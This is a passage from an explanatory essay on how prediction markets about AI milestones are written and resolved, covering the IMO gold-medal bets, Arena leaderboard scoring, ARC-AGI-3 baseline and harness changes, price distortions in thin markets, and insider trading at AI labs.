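Christiano also had a rule for companies that reported times for only some problems. Suppose a system solves one of the second day's problems almost instantly, solves another in three hours, and gives no time for the last. Christiano would assume that it had divided the day equally between the two slow problems, which allows 2¼ hours for each. A two-hour solution would therefore count, but the three-hour one would be too late. He didn't expect this to come up, and thought a company was more likely to give no times at all. If that company also wouldn't answer his questions and its system seemed to need enormous computing power,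 he would assume it had taken too long.

Christiano also said how he would settle the bet if the evidence stayed unclear, a case few resolution criteria cover. If nobody could tell how a contest jury would have graded the proofs, and the company had no defensible claim to gold, he would use his own probability that the answers deserved gold. If he put it at 60%, the bet would count as 60% won. This is less arbitrary than Kalshi's use of the last traded price, because it depends on evidence about the event rather than on how traders were betting when trading stopped.

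The market's price fell from about 85% early in 2025 to 45% shortly before the Olympiad, with about 2,900 traders. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. By mid-November 2025 the market had resolved Yes, with Christiano, the judge with the most to lose, confirming the result. Because he conceded, traders never found out what would have happened if the two judges had disagreed.

The choice of gold as the threshold also mattered a great deal. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which his rules usually took to be Problem 6. Neither system solved Problem 6 in 2025, so a market on that prediction would very likely have resolved No on the same evidence. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.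 With a slightly different set of problems, equally capable systems might have missed gold.

### Detailed rules and old prices

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* settled most of these points from the start. Only the 2025 problems counted, and the AI had the same time as the students but no limit on computing power. It could not search the internet or have had access to the problems beforehand. Reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest, which left time for grading but not much for the solutions to get into a new model's training data.

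OpenAI's description of its result meets each of these conditions, and Google DeepMind's official certificate came well before the deadline. The market should therefore have resolved Yes, although a search did not find the final ruling.

This market's rules did not cover how many attempts an AI could make, whereas Christiano had required a single submission. One trader thought an AI should have only one attempt, because a student hands in one answer to each problem. Another replied that if a computer checks the proofs, an AI can make a billion attempts, since what matters is whether it finds a proof. Attempts at proofs in ordinary language are limited in practice, because nobody will grade ten versions of each answer.

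A saved web page can also show a price that is months older than the date on the copy. Manifold had the market at 77% with 52 traders in January 2025, and at 38% with 318 traders on 9 July, just before the contest. But a copy of the same page saved in November 2025 shows a price of 69% and only 142 traders. The number of people who have traded in a market can't go down, so the price in the November copy must be from some time between January and July. Anyone who trusted the copy's date would think that traders were still unsure about gold four months after two companies had announced it.

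One reason for the fall from 77% to 38% was that, in March 2025, leading models scored under 5% on the problems of the American olympiad that helps select the national team. They had mostly trained on questions with short answers, which a program can check, and were poor at writing proofs. Gemini 2.5 scored about 25% soon afterwards, but the problems had been public for two weeks by then.

### Models the public could use

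Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) was meant to exclude secret systems. Some people outside the laboratory had to be able to run the model before the contest and get gold-level solutions from it once the problems appeared. This ruled out OpenAI's experimental model and Google DeepMind's advanced version of Gemini. The author, a user called Lovre, wanted to prevent any information about the problems from reaching a model before the test.

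Lovre resolved the market No on 29 July. The main evidence was that no public model had come close to gold in an evaluation by MathArena, which tests models on recent competitions. But a trader asked whether a new paper counted. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang had models check and correct their own proofs, and reported gold with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could use before the Olympiad.

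Lovre objected that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled solutions many times. Traders on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, which had a similar condition, had the same argument. One found a footnote about small hints for Problems 1 and 2, and complained that the paper gave no time limits. Even without the hints, it was unclear whether the result would qualify, because the model existed before the contest but the method of checking and correcting did not, and nobody had written a rule on whether the method was part of "the AI". The trader who wanted to exclude it added that they were "not a disinterested party".

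The trader on Lovre's market also asked for more time, since other people might find better prompts for the old models. Lovre replied that good prompts prove very little once the solutions are public. Any model would get a perfect score from a prompt that contains the full solution, and researchers who know the answers can give smaller clues without meaning to. This is a strong argument for a short deadline, but the market's rules didn't include one. The rules called for seeking the community's view in complicated cases, and Lovre resolved the market after calling it "a clear NO".

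Lovre offered a test of the decision. If somebody found a prompting method that won gold on the 2025 problems with one of the old models, and exactly the same method then got gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems, Lovre would admit the mistake and pay everyone who had bet on Yes twice what they would have won, in mana. The 2026 problems didn't exist yet, so nobody could slip their answers into a prompt.

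### A medal or a prize

In spring 2025, a trader on Manifold pointed out that AI's chance of gold was about 30% on real-money markets but about 70% on Manifold. If the contracts had been the same, one group would have been badly wrong, but another trader suggested that the real-money markets were "probably about an open source AI getting gold".

The 30% very likely came from Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, where Yes cost 30 cents around April, after $88,019 in trades. Its title and rules summary were about an AI winning a gold medal, but under the full terms it would pay only if somebody won the IMO Grand Challenge or the grand prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a prize fund from the trading firm XTX Markets. The IMO Grand Challenge requires a team to release its AI as open source before the first day of the Olympiad, so that anyone can check that it hasn't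 seen the problems.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no plans to publish their best systems, so the difference in rules could explain the whole gap. If both prices were right and any prize winner would also have satisfied Manifold's rules, the chance of a gold score without a prize was 70% − 30% = 40%, which was higher than the chance of a prize. People who had read only the title of Kalshi's contract would have thought they were buying something worth 70 cents for 30. The play-money traders may also have been too optimistic, but nobody can test that by moving cash between the sites.

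Yudkowsky had seen this problem in the original bet. He called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the bet resolve No even if AI had the ability, so he based his own estimate on technical capability.

Polymarket's 2025 contract had the same obstacle but less clear wording. The first sentence of the rules on Struct promises a Yes if any AI "gets a gold medal" at the Olympiad by the end of the year. The next names the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize as the source, and the last promises a Yes if either source demonstrates that an AI has won "the challenge/prize". There are at least three ways to read this:

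| Reading | What would count | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A medal in the literal sense | An AI officially enters and receives a medal | No, because only students can enter |
| A gold-medal score | An AI earns enough points for gold | Yes |
| One of the named prizes | A prize body declares an AI the winner | No, unless a prize body did so |

In the last recorded trades, Yes cost 0.1 cents and No cost 99.9. One trader paid 4 cents for about 44 Yes shares, which would have been worth $44 if the market had resolved Yes. Another spent $99.90 on No to gain 10 cents if it resolved No. These prices mean that traders were almost certain of a No, although a search did not find Polymarket's official ruling. The traders were betting on a narrower question, though the price made it look as if they had missed two gold-medal results.

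### Perfect scores and a falling price

Polymarket opened a contract on the 2026 Olympiad in November 2025, four months after the gold-medal scores, and reused the earlier wording with new dates. In June 2026, Yes cost 82 cents, but there was little money behind this price. According to trades on Struct, the contract had 99 traders and about $6,000 in volume, and one user bought No at 18 cents in most of that week's trades.

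AI models did better in 2026 than in 2025. At the Olympiad in Shanghai that July, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote solved all six problems and scored 42 out of 42, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Two days later, hvg.hu's *100%-os eredményt ért el két AI a Nemzetközi Matematikai Diákolimpián* (2026) reported that two AI models had achieved full marks; the other was Huawei's Celia. A summary on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* adds that official Olympiad graders verified both scores, and that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others also scored 42 in independent tests.

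By late August, the price of Yes had fallen to about 20 cents. Polymarket's page showed 15% at the top and 22% further down, probably because one of the figures was older. Total volume had reached $10,014, so roughly $4,000 in trades had moved the price by more than 60 points. Someone who bought No at 18 cents in June could have sold it for about 80 cents.

The summary on Polymarket's page attributes the fall to the literal meaning of a medal. Olympiad rules admit only school students under 20, and no AI had entered the contest. But both facts were already true in June, when Yes cost 82 cents. Some traders may have expected one of the prize bodies to declare a winner in July and given up when none did. Others may have read the source rule for the first time after the perfect scores failed to settle the bet. The open-source condition is also hard to meet. RedNote promised to release its model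 as open source "in the near future", which would be too late because the rule requires publication before the contest begins.

This contract's price is a misleading measure of AI's ability in mathematics, because it was high before AI achieved the first perfect scores and low afterwards.

### The letter of the rules or their purpose

The argument for a strict reading is that it is fair to the people who have bet. A trader who paid 70 cents for No on Kalshi may have correctly concluded that no laboratory would meet the open-source condition. If the judge then ruled for Yes because two secret systems had earned gold-medal scores, that trader would lose money despite having read the terms correctly. Other traders would start betting on what the judge might consider reasonable, which is harder to predict than a written condition. Steptoe recommends that exchanges define their terms precisely,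 name the sources that control the result, and limit their own discretion before anyone places a bet.

Supporters of a looser reading care about what other people learn from the price. People look at a contract called "AI wins IMO gold medal" to learn how good AI is at mathematics, and few of them check what the IMO Grand Challenge requires. A strict resolution rewards traders who expected AI to fail as well as those who had read the rules. It also records a No for a year in which Olympiad coordinators certified a gold-medal score, which will mislead anyone who later uses the record to measure how well traders forecast AI.

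Both sides have a point, but the strict reading is better for deciding who gets paid. The harm that worries the other side comes mostly from the title, which an exchange can change without affecting payouts. The title "Will an AI win the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize?" would have described Kalshi's terms accurately, and few people would have compared that market's price with Manifold's. Polymarket's rules would have needed more work, because their first and last sentences set different conditions.

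Judges can also announce how they will read unclear rules, as Christiano did. The earlier they do this the better, since every clarification helps some traders and hurts others. When Christiano ruled out the 2024 Olympiad, bets on a quick win with old problems lost some of their value, but the people holding them still had five months to sell. Traders in Lovre's market learned how the judge would treat hints and repeated attempts only after the market had closed.

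## Benchmarks that change while a bet is open

The judges of the 2025 Olympiad bets argued about rules, but the exam stayed the same. Many other AI milestone bets depend on benchmarks whose maintainers can change the scoring, replace questions, choose a new human baseline or stop publishing results while a bet is open.

### How Arena turns votes into a score

On Arena, the leaderboard behind Kalshi's AI markets, a user types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The site then finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, assuming that a model with a lead of d points wins with probability

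P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of comparisons, and a lead of 100 means about 64%.

Only the gaps between ratings affect this formula. If Arena added 100 points to every model, the formula would predict the same votes, so the site has to set the overall level by convention. That choice doesn't affect a bet on which model is first, but it could decide a bet on a score of 1550. In November 2026, Arena changed how it anchors scores on its leaderboard for AI agents, renamed one measure and retired another, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. The Kalshi and Polymarket score contracts use the text leaderboard instead, but re-anchoring that leaderboard could move a model past a threshold without any improvement in its answers.

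Voters also like answers that look thorough. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, therefore introduced style control, which counts the length of each answer and the number of headers, bold phrases and list items. In effect, the site replaces d in the formula with

d + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in headers) + b₃ × (difference in bold) + b₄ × (difference in lists)

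and estimates the b values from the votes along with the ratings. Suppose two models give equally good advice, but one writes at twice the length and wins 57% of the time. Without style control, it gets a lead of 50 points. With style control, the length term accounts for most of those wins and the lead shrinks towards zero. The correction can go too far, since some long answers win because they contain more useful information.

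A score contract has to state whether style control is on or off, because each model's score differs between the two settings. Kalshi's ladders use the score with style control off, and Robinhood told its customers which box to tick when they checked the result. Polymarket's ladder for the end of 2026 also uses the score with style control off, according to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*. Without style control, a company could help Yes win by making its model's answers longer and adding bullet points.

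Contracts on which model is best also need a rule for ties. Struct recorded $1.96 million in trades on one such contract, on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, which sets the terms for contracts on which model will be first, uses a measure called Rank (UB). A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning that their margins of error lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Kalshi breaks the tie by Arena score, then by number of votes, and then in favour of the model that came out first.

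The score should nearly always decide the outcome. No model can be clearly better than the one with the highest score, so that model always shares first place and wins the tie-break. The number of votes matters only when two leaders have the same score, and the older model then has an advantage because it has had longer to collect votes. The terms also cover renamed models and exclude any revision made after the contract expires. But they don't mention style control, which could change which model has the highest score.

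### Two prices that don't fit together

In June 2026, Kalshi's contract on a score of at least 1550 before July stood near 67%, while its contract on the same score before January 2027 stood near 34%. Under identical rules, the contract with the later deadline can't sensibly have the lower price at the same moment.

If both prices had been available at the same time, a trader could have bought Yes on the January contract for 34 cents and No on the July contract for 33 cents, and been certain of getting back at least $1. Traders would very likely have kept doing this until the prices changed enough to eliminate the guaranteed profit.

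Different rules are one possible explanation. The July rules on Solflare require the score with style control removed, so a January contract with style control on would have used a different score. But Kalshi's previous ladder also removed style control, as does Polymarket's for the end of 2026, so it would be odd if only the January contract kept it on.

The prices more likely came from different times. Solflare's page doesn't date its prices, and the July contract's price moved a lot. It was 25% on 28 March, when 34% for the January contract would have made sense. A January price of 34% would also have made sense at the very end of June if no model had reached 1550 and the July price had collapsed. If a contract trades rarely, its displayed price can also be days or weeks old. Without the time of each quote, the two prices aren't evidence that traders were irrational.

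### How a company can improve its position

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how AI companies can rank higher on Arena without building a better model. Some test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Companies with closed models also get more of Arena's data than open-source developers do, which lets them fit their models to the kinds of questions Arena's users ask.

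Private testing can raise a company's best score even if all the versions it tests are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten versions and chance typically moves each score by about 8 points. The best of the ten will on average score about 12 points above its true level. Later votes should bring it back down, but a contract on reaching 1550 by a deadline can pay out on a brief peak.

The paper also found that Arena had removed many models without telling their developers, and argued that these removals make the rankings less reliable. When two models haven't been matched directly, comparing them depends on their results against shared opponents, and each removal leaves fewer of those. Arena now records new models and changes in method in its public *Leaderboard Changelog*, which refers readers to GitHub for removals, so a trader has to check both.

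Despite these problems, Arena can still be useful for settling bets. A trader who expects a company to do well at private testing can include that in the price. But someone who reads the price as a forecast of AI ability will be misled if the company has mainly become better at pleasing Arena's voters.

### A human baseline that moved

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline.

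Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* resolves to Yes if the benchmark's creators find that a model scored at or above the human baseline during the year. When traders began betting, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among those who had tried it, usually about ten people. Each level's score was capped at 100%, so a perfect total required matching or beating the second-best person on every level. One trader finished a game in 469 actions, fewer than the baseline of 577, but scored only 76.6% because of a couple of slow levels.

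ARC Prize changed the scoring rules for ARC-AGI-3 on 14 April. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could decide the old baseline, so the new baseline is the median person's result on each level. The maximum score for a single level also rose from 100% to 115%, so a player can make up for a weak result on one level with strong results on others.

Traders on Manifold described the scoring as having a quadratic penalty, meaning that it squares the ratio of the baseline action count to the player's. Suppose the second-best person finished a level in 40 actions and the median person in 60. An AI that took 60 actions would have scored (40/60)², or 44%, under the old rule, but would score 100% under the new one.

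ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point overall, for people and AI alike. That average is of very little use in judging a bet on reaching 100%, which depends on scores at the top of the scale. One trader sold 770 mana of No because of the change but still thought No was likely. The questions also changed on the same day. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 games, all among the 25 that the public can play.

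In Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, the market's creator would have preferred to keep the original scoring, since people had traded on it. But ARC Prize doesn't publish the results on its private games in enough detail for anyone else to recalculate the scores, so the creator accepted the new ones and admitted to being "pretty annoyed by this".

### One model with two scores

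In mid-2026, the market on matching the human baseline stood at 16%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that show the game to the model and pass back its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

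| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other Standard scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming a harness. If Faisal's lower figures are for the Standard harness, these must be Provider Adapter scores.

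OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The effort setting also affects scores. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% very probably satisfies the Manifold rule. The rule leaves the evaluation to the benchmark's creator, ARC Prize, which lists the score among its own results. ARC Prize defines 100% as matching the median person's efficiency. The market's rules don't mention a harness, and ARC Prize's official testing policy includes tests both with and without one because they "answer different evaluation questions".

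Traders who bought No still have a reasonable complaint. The Decoder reported that the official leaderboard allowed no custom harnesses at launch, and some traders had taken that into account. There was a good reason for the ban. According to the same report, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter isn't tailored to particular games in that way, but ARC Prize still treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. No model has reached 100% with the Standard harness (the best score is Fable 5.2's 81.2%), so if the market had required it, the answer so far would be No.

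The market's title allows an even looser reading, because many people would take "above human scores" to mean better than an average person. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra passed 48% in September, even with the Standard harness, but on a private set that ARC Prize considers easier. So the answer to when AI passed human scores could be September, November or not yet, depending on the human baseline and the harness.

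Traders on another market argued at length about harnesses, but the answer did not affect the result. The market was Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* In April, its creator suggested excluding scaffolds, meaning extra software around a model, because otherwise the winner might be whichever company first submitted one for checking. A trader replied that nobody could define scaffolding objectively, and the creator admitted having argued the opposite side in an earlier market. GPT-6 Astra then passed 50% with both harnesses before any other company's model had done so with either, so OpenAI won on any reading of the question.

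### Benchmarks that run out, and results that never appear

A benchmark can also stop being informative without any change to its rules. On ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, ten entries in ARC Prize's results table share the top score of 98.5%, so a bet on which company leads would depend on the tie-break. Organisers usually respond to saturation with a harder test, and Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. Companies then have less reason to report scores on the old test, which is a problem for anyone with a long-running bet on it.

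Sometimes the company that maintains a measure drops it while a forecast is open. One question in a forecasting survey for 2025 was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, the danger that its models could change people's beliefs, from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April, and the organisers voided the question, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI chose both the categories and the ratings, so forecasters had to predict its policy as well as its models' abilities. The 40% was in effect the chance of a higher rating if the category survived, and nobody can now check how good that estimate was.

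Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* resolves as ambiguous if no result from 2026 appears. The benchmark tests models on research and engineering problems like those that delay OpenAI's own projects, and outsiders depend on OpenAI to publish the scores. Traders thought a score of 30% to 40% was most likely and gave it a 20% chance.

An ambiguous outcome protects traders from losing a bet because of a company's silence, but it can also distort the price. Suppose the best score is equally likely to be above or below 40%, and OpenAI would publish a high score 90% of the time but a low one only 45% of the time. Two-thirds of published scores would then be high, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.225) = 0.67. Traders whose bets only count if a score is published should therefore pay about 67 cents for a high score, although its real probability is 50%.

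Under the same rules, if the questions change, the latest official version counts. If a model scored 55% on the old questions and the best score on a harder new set was 30%, the market would apparently have to use 30%, so the recorded answer could fall in a year when every model improved.

### What better rules cost

Many of these disputes come from gaps in the rules that a question's author could have closed in advance. The rewritten IQ contract froze the conversion table and named someone to run the test if TrackingAI stopped, though every such rule has drawbacks.

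The most basic protection against a changing benchmark is to name a fixed version in the contract. Polymarket's 2025 contract on ARC-AGI-2 named the benchmark, the private set of questions, a score of 85% and ARC Prize as the only body that could confirm it. That leaves much less to argue about than a phrase like "human level". But a fixed version is only useful while somebody still runs it, and a trader might wait years for a result on a test that companies no longer run. The creator of Manifold's 50% market also couldn't recover the original scoring from about three weeks earlier.

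Saving a copy of the leaderboard takes little effort and prevents arguments about what the site showed on the closing day, but the downloadable data can differ from the web page. In a discussion called *Text style control is out of sync*, a user pointed out that Arena's website had Gemini Flash 3.5 in its top ten while the downloadable data left it out. Somebody at Arena then updated the file by hand. A trader who had saved the file instead of the web page would have had the wrong ranking. A copy also can't show what a model would have scored under rules that the organiser has since abandoned.

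Naming a successor lets a bet be settled even if the original benchmark closes, but the new test may measure something else. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, which is a different ability from learning an unfamiliar game. A successor can also arrive before the original is finished. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* began with the prize for ARC-AGI-2 and also allows for an officially designated successor. By December 2026, four teams had passed the 85% needed for the ARC-AGI-2 prize, while the $700,000 prize for ARC-AGI-3 remained unclaimed. If the question's author treated ARC-AGI-3 as the successor, the question could resolve to No even though teams had passed the ARC-AGI-2 threshold.

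The rules should also state which AI systems count, preferably before anyone bets. Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* defined "model" in late February 2026, less than six weeks before the deadline and after a Gemini model had already scored 84.6%. The definition allowed general-purpose software such as Claude Code but not software built for ARC-AGI. The distinction is sensible, but drawing it that late could help some traders and hurt others.

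The market on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which had 15 traders, has much more thorough rules. They allow tools and web browsing, but an AI can't submit several answers and keep the best one. Using the AI also can't cost more than paying people to solve the problems. To apply that limit, somebody has to estimate what it would cost to pay people for each problem, including the ones they fail to solve. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, makes the final decision. Detailed rules like these leave less room for argument about the wording, but they give the judge more to estimate and traders more to read.

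Even carefully written betting rules can't list testing arrangements that don't exist yet. Nobody betting in March could have known that ARC Prize would later report scores with a Provider Adapter. Requiring results to follow the organiser's own policy doesn't fully solve the problem. ARC Prize's policy caps a test run at $10,000, but its published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. A trader who wanted to reject the 99.9% score could have cited that limit.

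The rules will still have some gaps, so they need a default outcome, and the choice of default affects the price from the first day. Polymarket's ladder for the end of 2026 resolves No if the Arena leaderboard becomes permanently unavailable. If traders put the chance of that at 2%, a Yes contract on a score they were otherwise certain of would be worth 98 cents. Returning everyone's stake would be fairer to Yes holders, but a trader who bought at 30 cents and saw the price rise to 90 would lose the whole gain.

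## Why a price can differ from the real probability

A contract's price can be inaccurate even when its rules are clear. It can trade at 69 cents when everyone watching it thinks the chance of Yes is 80%, because the payout is three years away.

### Money that traders can't use while they wait

Suppose a trader gives a milestone an 80% chance, the exchange will pay out in three years, and a safe investment elsewhere earns 5% a year. Eighty cents in three years is worth 80/1.05³, or about 69 cents, today, so the trader should pay at most that for Yes. The limit for No is 20/1.05³, or about 17 cents, which is its price when Yes costs 83 cents. If Yes costs between 69 and 83 cents, the trader does better with the safe investment.

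A contract's price can differ from the real probability because traders forgo interest on the money they lock up. Two people who take opposite sides of a three-year contract put up a dollar between them, and the winner receives that dollar at the end without interest. Many milestone contracts pay Yes holders as soon as the milestone happens, but No holders have to wait until the deadline.

Long waits distort the prices of unlikely events most. A trader who thinks a milestone has a 2% chance of happening within five years, and who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, should pay at most 98/1.05⁵, or about 77 cents, for No. The trader therefore has no reason to bet against the milestone even if Yes costs 23 cents, more than ten times what they think it is worth.

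Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest. Kalshi pays a variable 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to customers who keep a minimum balance. At that rate, waiting costs the trader in the first example only about 1.5% a year, and the range shrinks to roughly 77 to 81 cents. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on certain markets. According to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*, the first ones were political and geopolitical, such as the 2028 American presidential election. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem* argues that without such interest, traders pay a hidden cost to hold a long-term position.

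A loan against an open bet would also free the money, and Manifold has at times lent its users mana this way. Even with play money, a trader who waits for a bet to resolve can't use the same mana for other bets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) describes a tournament in which 999 people each started with $1,000 in play money. The top traders preferred markets that would resolve quickly, and thought hard about when to leave a market even if they expected the price to keep moving their way.

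Readers can also work backwards from a price to the range of beliefs that fit it. If traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, anyone who puts the chance between 71% and 87% has no reason to trade at 75 cents three years before the payout. The effect is much smaller for a bet on an IQ score within a year, where someone who puts the chance at 80% would stay out only at prices between 76 and 81 cents.

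### How little money moves a small market

Polymarket's contract on an AI gold medal at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad shows how easily a price can move. In June 2026, a user had an order to buy No at 30 cents, which kept Yes at about 70 cents. Struct's list of trades shows that this user bought 10.63 shares from someone selling No and another 99.37 when someone spent about $70 on Yes. The two trades total exactly 110 shares, so the order was probably completely filled. A day later, the next buyer of Yes spent $7 and paid 81 cents a share.

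The market's implied chance of an AI winning gold rose by 11 percentage points overnight. There may have been news, but the end of a $33 order is enough to explain the jump. The market's 384 transactions averaged about $16, and it had $1,596 in liquidity, the money available to trade against.

A mistake in such a market can last because traders earn little by correcting it. Suppose a careful trader had put the chance of Yes at 60% when No cost 18 cents. By that estimate, each No share was worth 40 cents. But if only $30 of No was for sale at that price, the trader could buy 167 shares and expect to gain about $37. That is little money for an evening spent reading the rules and the mathematics news, and the trader would have to wait to receive it.

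An exchange can pay traders to keep large buy and sell orders open, so that a small purchase moves the price less. Readers can check the volume and use the average price over a week or two instead of the latest price. In a market with $6,000 in total volume, even that average may reflect the opinions of only two or three people.

### Fees and long shots

Fees widen the range of prices at which nobody wants to trade. With a fee of 1 cent per contract, someone who believes the probability is 80% will buy Yes only below 79 cents and No only below 19 cents, so they have no reason to trade while Yes is between 79 and 81 cents. Fees had even less effect on the Olympiad contract, where they came to $5 on about $6,000 of trading. Fees matter more for cheap contracts, since a 1-cent fee is half the price of a 2-cent share.

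Cheap contracts are also subject to long-shot bias, the tendency of bettors to pay more for unlikely outcomes than the odds justify. This is partly because a small stake with a huge possible win is fun. Betting against unlikely outcomes is dull and ties up far more money. If an event has a 1% chance and Yes costs 4 cents, No costs 96 cents and is worth 99 cents on average. Buying No therefore returns about 3% on average, less than a safe investment would earn in a year.

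In August 2023, Polymarket had a contract on the Second Coming of Christ by the end of the month. It cost 2 cents, and people had put in $5,283. Scott Alexander thought it valuable to learn that real-money traders could push such a price almost to zero. But if every monthly contract cost 2 cents, reading the prices as probabilities would imply a chance of 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, within a year.

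It is therefore safer to read a price of a few cents as "unlikely" than as an exact probability. Some of the 9 cents that traders paid in March 2026 for an Arena score of at least 1600 may have been for the excitement of the bet. Adding the prices of several unlikely years or scores also adds up the bias in each price.

### Why play money can still inform

Real money doesn't necessarily prevent wishful betting. In the summer of 2023, researchers announced that a material called LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor, and prices on the claim reached the 40s or 50s on Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket. The smartest physicists Alexander knew were very skeptical, and the claim turned out to be false. He concluded that informed bettors had too little money in the markets to outweigh people who wanted the exciting story to be true.

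Manifold's users get some mana, the site's play money, for free, so they can bet carelessly without losing real money. But mana is scarce, and people who have won a lot of it can place larger bets than newcomers. In the LK-99 market, proven forecasters and other well-known users placed the biggest bets on No, while people with no such record placed the biggest bets on Yes. Users can also move play money into a market faster than real money. Alexander bet 10,000 mana and $100 on No, and would have bet more on Kalshi if the deposit hadn't taken so long.

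A play-money price can be informative if enough people with good track records have bet on it. Readers can check this by looking at the list of traders rather than the size of the payouts.

### Winnings that may be worth little

A bet on transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, may pay out just when money has lost much of its value. If the AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to collect. If it makes everyone rich, another hundred dollars won't matter much, and if it wrecks the financial system, the exchange may be unable to pay.

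To see how much this could lower a price, let v be the value of a dollar if Yes comes true, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. A trader who believes the probability is q and pays a price p breaks even when qv(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, so the highest price worth paying is

p = qv / (qv + 1 − q)

For someone who believes the chance is 30%, the results are:

| Value of a dollar if Yes comes true | Highest price worth paying for Yes |
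|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 cents |
| A quarter as much | 10 cents |
| The same | 30 cents |
| Three times as much | 56 cents |

The last row is one reply to the argument. Programmers who expect AI to take their jobs would need money most if it did, so they might pay extra for Yes as insurance. Money could also be more useful after a breakthrough because investments might grow much faster. Nobody knows v, so we can't tell whether the price is above or below the real probability.

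Another reply is that the payout can come long before the transformation. The AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket depend only on an announcement by OpenAI. The announcement wouldn't immediately make money worthless, and the winners might have years to spend theirs. Traders can also sell early. Someone who buys at 10 cents and sells at 40 as the evidence builds makes a profit while money is still useful. But selling early requires a later buyer, and the last buyers still face the original problem.

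The argument is convincing for bets on human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect if Yes won. It is much weaker for an announcement of AGI, and it hardly applies to an IQ score, since money kept its value when GPT-5.6 passed 130 on the offline test.

People who disagree about extinction can still bet if the sceptic pays first. Suppose the sceptic hands over $100 now and gets back $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. At 5% interest, that $200 is worth about $123 today, so taking the $100 is a good deal for anyone who thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is above 19%. The worried person gets the money while it is useful, but the sceptic has to trust that person to repay it.

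### People who already know the answer

Staff at AI laboratories often know a model's scores and release date before outside traders do. In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information.

The suspicious bets on OpenAI go well beyond one release. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the data platform Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts that seemed to rely on inside knowledge. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. The timing suggests inside knowledge, but some of the traders may have been following public rumours. OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that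 the person had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets.

The case for allowing insiders to trade is that their trades make prices more accurate. If prices are meant to inform the public, it seems odd to exclude the people who know most. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the site because "it creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market."

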